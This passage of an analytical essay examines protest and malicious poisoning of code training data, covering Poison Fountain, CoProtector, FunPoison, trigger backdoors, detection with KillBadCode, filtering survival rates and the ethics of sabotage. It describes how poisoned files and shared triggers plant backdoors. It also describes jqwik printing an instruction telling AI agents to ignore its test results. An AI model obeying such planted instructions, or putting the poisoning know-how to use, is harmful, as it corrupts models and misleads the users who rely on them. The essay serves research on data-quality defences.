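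Link soon advised people not to use version 1.10.0 and replaced it. The user guide for jqwik 1.10.1 includes an "Anti-AI Usage Clause" and explains that the library prints an instruction for AI agents not to use it. The message is visible unless the user chooses to hide it from the terminal. This is closer to CoProtector's notice, but the message also includes an instruction to ignore jqwik's test results. An agent that ignored them while continuing to work on the program could miss a real bug.

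### Whether a pipeline needs to know the motive

The motive behind a file hardly matters to whether a pipeline should keep it. A file with swapped branches is a poor example of programming whether a protester, an attacker or a tired employee wrote it, and the developer may want to remove it in every case. Investigating the motive would take time, and the answer would often be a guess. Treating self-declared protesters more leniently would also give attackers a reason to claim they were protesting.

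The argument for distinguishing protest sabotage from malicious poisoning is that removing the flagged file may not be enough. In the example with a million files, KillBadCode would leave 590 poisoned ones behind. These would make up less than 0.1% of the corpus, so if their faults were unrelated, the clean code would probably counteract them. If they all carried the same rare trigger, they would be more than twice the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in models of every size tested. KillBadCode would probably catch more files with a shared trigger, but a developer would still have to worry about the few it missed.

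A suspected backdoor calls for testing the model as well as cleaning the data. Deleting the files does not remove the backdoor from models already trained on them, and ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to include the trigger. The files can help with testing, because they may show which insecure behaviour the attacker wanted, and so which vulnerability to specify in CodeScan.

General sabotage needs a different test. If it has done much damage, the model's scores on ordinary programming problems should fall, as they did with FunPoison. If scores don't fall, a developer has some reason to think the remaining faults did little harm, but the model could still have a backdoor.

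If an owner has poisoned a repository to keep it out of training, a developer who removes the poison and trains on the rest is still using the code without the owner's consent. BigCode's opt-out system let owners refuse regardless of their code's quality, and a developer could treat a poisoning notice as an opt-out request too.

Consent and legal permission may differ. Several OSnews readers pointed out that jqwik's open-source licence does not prohibit use with language models. Another replied that models violate the licence when they reproduce code without the required licence information. A model developer could honour an owner's objection without settling that dispute, but would lose the project from its training data.

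Consent matters less for Poison Fountain. Its founders object to AI itself and generate faulty code for crawlers to collect, so there is no ordinary project whose owner has refused permission. A model developer loses nothing of value by dropping it. CoProtector and FunPoison put poison alongside or inside code that people wrote for real use, so the developer has to decide whether to give up that code as well.

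A developer can also combine the two responses, leaving out the whole project to respect a notice and still testing the model if files from that project were in earlier training data and share a suspicious pattern. Neither step requires knowing whether the stated motive is sincere.

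## What volunteer sabotage does to data quality

Supporters of protest sabotage often say that a little poison is enough to do harm. Zhang and colleagues found that 39.5% of the 306 threads on Poison Fountain's forum contained claims that the sabotage works, and 16.3% contained scepticism. Three Monash University researchers wrote in an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff (2026), that 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of AI models of any size. Landymore (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that Poison Fountain could in theory trouble the industry if it reached a large enough scale.

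### From 250 documents to a worse model

The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which a trigger phrase made models write gibberish. If anything, that experiment is evidence against general damage, because the models still wrote coherently without the trigger even though the poisoned documents were partly gibberish. In the fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models scored about the same as unpoisoned ones on standard language tests.

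In January 2026, a commenter in atomic128's thread *Poison Fountain*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, asked how poison that changes with every request could achieve a specific, measurable goal, since the published method was so different.

Faulty code without a trigger is diluted by working code, so its effect depends on its share of the corpus. In the experiments described earlier, the lowest share that clearly harmed a model was 1%, when StarCoderBase trained on FunPoison's output. In the training version of The Stack v3, 1% would be 49 billion tokens, or about 29 million documents as long as those in the gibberish experiment. A set of 250 such documents would make up about 0.000009% of the corpus. Another Hacker News commenter asked what would happen if someone flooded GitHub with a few thousand poisoned repositories. Five thousand would be about 0.002% of the 224 million repositories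 in The Stack v3.

A few faulty files could matter more where the corpus has little good code of the same kind. If a corpus had 30 correct examples of a rarely used library, 10 faulty ones would make up a quarter of the total. That might damage a model's knowledge of the library, but it would not ruin the model as a whole.

### What flawed training code teaches a model

Ordinary bad code offers another way to estimate the damage. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used the scanner Semgrep to check 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack against 686 rules about security, maintainability and other qualities. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions as flawed and another 0.84% as invalid Python. The researchers checked 400 of the reported flaws by hand and judged 97.75% to be real.

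They then fine-tuned two copies of a DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters. One copy trained on all the functions, and the other trained on the 94% that remained after the researchers removed the flawed and invalid ones. Each model then wrote the same 551,641 functions from descriptions. HumanEval separately tested whether the models could solve programming problems:

| | Before fine-tuning | All data | Cleaned data |
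|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generated functions with a flaw | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Generated functions with invalid syntax | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of flawed functions by almost two-thirds. It made no real difference to problem-solving, where the two models' scores of 51% and 50% differ by only about two problems. In one example, both models wrote a working function to hash a vehicle listing's number. The model trained on all the data used MD5, which is outdated and insecure, while the model trained on the cleaned data used the more secure SHA-256.

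The campaigners are therefore right that a model can learn bad habits from a small share of bad code, and a test that checks only results may not reveal them. But the effect was roughly proportional, with flaws in about 5% of the training functions and about 6% of the generated ones.

The study reveals less about logic errors like Poison Fountain's. The researchers used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the results, so they measured only flaws that it recognises. Only 37 of the rules concerned correctness, and swapped branches would probably pass them all. The published totals give these approximate numbers of flaws in the generated code:

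| Type of flaw | All data | Cleaned data | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |

Correctness flaws, the type closest to Poison Fountain's, fell the least. The model may have learned some of them in pretraining, which the cleaning did not affect. It may also make such mistakes without having copied them. The results come from fine-tuning one small model in one programming language, so the effect in pretraining could differ.

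*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of 114 papers, identifies 12 recurring links between problems in training data and problems in generated code. Some of the evidence for these links comes from controlled experiments, and some comes only from researchers' analysis of their own results. The review presents better training data as one of several ways to improve generated code, along with testing, dependency checks and repairs after the model has written it.

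### From web page to training set

Poison can affect a model only if it survives every stage between the web page and the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities, each of which applies only to what survived the stage before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page survives filtering)

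About one page in 30 had a comment section. Text extraction preserved about seven in ten of the simulated comments, and the filters kept about one in 18 of the remaining pages. Poison could therefore get into the training set through about one page in 750. A volunteer who poisoned their own website would not need a comment section, but the poison would still have to survive extraction and filtering.

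Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters only slightly more often than poisoned pages (7.2% compared with 5.5%), so the filters did not seem to be reacting to the poison itself.

These estimates are for web text, and the odds for code are different. The reproduced StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, but that figure covers only the filtering stage. Nobody knows how often AI companies' crawlers collect the code. If they rarely do, little of it would reach the training data, even if most of what they collect passes the filters.

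What a model learns from poison may also fade during later training. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. The table shows the results for their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens:

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
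|---|---:|---:|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| After fine-tuning on clean data | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, although the smallest model kept about 40%. This poison repeated a single message on a narrow subject. Poison Fountain's faults share no message, so a model would probably learn less from them, but nobody has tested this.

### Deliberate faults among accidental ones

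Public code already contains far more accidental faults than volunteers are known to have added. Improta and colleagues found 219,723 flawed functions in their Python dataset alone. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 Poison Fountain documents in six months of Common Crawl. The two figures count different things in different datasets, but the gap is very large.

The share of ordinary code that is faulty depends on the definition. An earlier study found flaws in 39% to 97% of the functions in three datasets, mostly because its checking tool flagged indentation and long lines. Improta and colleagues avoided this by formatting all the code first. Their figure of about 5% still isn't directly comparable to the 66.5% defect rate for Poison Fountain's code, because people found those defects by reading whole files and looking for broken logic.

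Accidental faults may also be easier for a model to learn. More than half of the flaws in the Python dataset were departures from best practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding or making a web request with no time limit. Many programmers leave out the same things, so the same omissions recur in the training data. Poison Fountain generates a new response to each request, so its faults may be less likely to repeat.

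AI-generated code is another large source of possible mistakes. In September 2026, AI agents drafted more than 40% of new pull requests on GitHub. Nobody knows how many changes to public code are faulty, but if one in a thousand of the site's 7.4 billion monthly commits introduced a fault, that would add 7.4 million faults a month.

Models also make mistakes that people rarely make. The DeepSeek-Coder model trained on all the data often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, or wrote an "if" statement whose two branches did the same thing. Newer models are much more capable and probably make fewer of these mistakes. Still, a popular coding assistant could repeat the same mistake across thousands of projects, and later models might learn it from that code.

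### Who pays

Nobody has measured how much protest sabotage harms any of the groups it affects, but large AI companies are best able to protect themselves. They can license data, generate synthetic code or go back to an older copy of a dataset. A commenter in atomic128's thread said that leading laboratories have large data-quality teams and test whether new data improves a model before using it. The comment was anonymous, so it is weak evidence, but other developers publish tests of this kind.

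Some protesters want companies to bear these extra costs. Aaron, who runs a tarpit, told Ars Technica in *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that companies pay for the resources their crawlers use on worthless pages. He hoped this would encourage them to ask permission or pay more creators. Critics had objected that tarpits waste energy. He replied that AI companies would use enormous amounts whether or not he switched his on.

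Companies may tolerate some poisoned data. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies would accept it in exchange for the useful material on Reddit (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026).

Builders of open models may have fewer alternatives to Common Crawl. According to Graf and colleagues, it supplies about 97% of the documents available for the open dataset Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. Open projects also publish their sources and filters, which could help an attacker, although the researchers did not measure by how much. They think developers of models for languages with little online text are particularly at risk, because poisoned text could make up a larger share of their data.

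Poisoning could protect the companies that already dominate AI, because a newcomer would have to collect its data after the poisoning began. A Hacker News commenter raised this concern, and another replied that industry insiders who own shares might welcome that protection. But there is no evidence that protest sabotage has stopped or seriously delayed an open project.

Academic researchers rely on the same public datasets. Improta and colleagues could test the effect of cleaning because The Stack is public. They couldn't trace the flaws in the original DeepSeek-Coder's output because its makers had not released the pretraining data. If poisoning discouraged developers from publishing datasets, fewer such studies would be possible. The team trained each model for about 48 hours on three graphics cards, and a group with that little equipment can't check billions of files for poison.

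The people who use a model's code are the least able to protect themselves, because they can't see what the model was trained on. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government may be more exposed because they use narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. The article gives no data, but its point about narrow datasets fits the experiments in which the harm depended on the share of poisoned data. A thousand faulty files would do far more harm in a dataset of 10,000 files than in one of a billion.

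A joke aimed at AI can also mislead people. AdNews reports that members of a Reddit group posted a false story that President Trump had died of rabies, and that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it for a time. It misled ordinary users who had asked whether he was dead. There is no evidence that the story had entered a model's training data, and the summary may have drawn on current posts instead. Reddit said it had taken no action against the group because its content was clearly satire.

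### Civil disobedience or harm to bystanders

In the article republished by Stuff, the Monash researchers argue that data poisoning can be a legitimate form of civil disobedience. They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and with workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. They accept that poisoning may break computer misuse laws in the United States or Britain, but think it could be justified if AI companies, with the state's approval, are violating people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help stabilise a constitutional system despite being illegal.

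Others have defended resistance to data collection more generally. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, connects data poisoning with make-up patterns artists designed to defeat facial recognition, and sees poisoning as a response to violations of artists' and users' moral rights. Agnew, McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied "technologies of resistance" as a way to give people more control over how others collect and use their data.

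Both arguments suit CoProtector and FunPoison better than Poison Fountain. A programmer who poisons their own repository is trying to control how their own work is used, much as someone wearing the make-up protects their own face. Poison Fountain generates new material to damage models, whether or not those models use anything its founders made.

Rawls also set stricter conditions for civil disobedience than the comparison with hotel workers suggests. He described it as a public, non-violent act by people willing to accept the legal consequences. A programmer who signs a poisoning notice comes close to meeting these conditions. Poison Fountain's founders announce what they are doing but remain anonymous, so nobody can hold them responsible.

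The main objection to poisoning is that it can hurt innocent people. The Monash researchers themselves note that people trust AI too much and that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. On Hacker News, one commenter asked what would happen if someone died after following a poisoned model's medical advice. Another replied that relying on a model for medical advice is already unsafe, and a third welcomed anything that would make people trust AI less.

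These replies don't answer the objection. People lose trust only when they notice mistakes, and a subtle error in working code could go unnoticed for years. Users harmed in the meantime would not have agreed to take that risk for someone else's protest. But the developer would share the blame, especially if it had ignored a notice or released the model without adequate testing.

In *AI poisoning*, a Polish blog post responding to the article in The Conversation, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that such attacks are an effective form of resistance. Tools that alter images protect only the artists who know about and use them, and people can often get around them. Attacks on individual users' AI applications affect few people, and companies eventually fix the weakness. Wilkowski concludes that an effective attack would have to make AI useless in at least some critical applications.

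Volunteer sabotage that made a model fail at important tasks would also harm people who depend on applications that use it, and may do so before the developer changes anything. If the poisoned data is too diluted to hurt users, it is also unlikely to make the model bad enough to put pressure on the developer.

Protesters can avoid this problem by slowing down data collection or by withholding their data. Tarpits can waste a crawler's time, although their pages may still end up in a dataset. Blocking crawlers adds nothing false to the data. Zhang and colleagues cite figures showing that more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. They also cite a study finding that more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in the web dataset C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

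But blocking does not always work. Ars Technica describes tarpits as a response to crawlers that ignore website owners' instructions, and a Hacker News commenter pointed out that a company could collect pages through an ordinary subscriber's browser. The best argument for poisoning one's own work is that a notice alone gives a company that gets around blocking little reason to stop.

Another commenter thought poison could work as a payment system, where companies that pay for data get a clean copy and those that take it without permission get a poisoned one. FunPoison's developers recommend something similar, with clean copies for authorised users. But as someone replied in the thread, Poison Fountain's statement does not read like such an offer.
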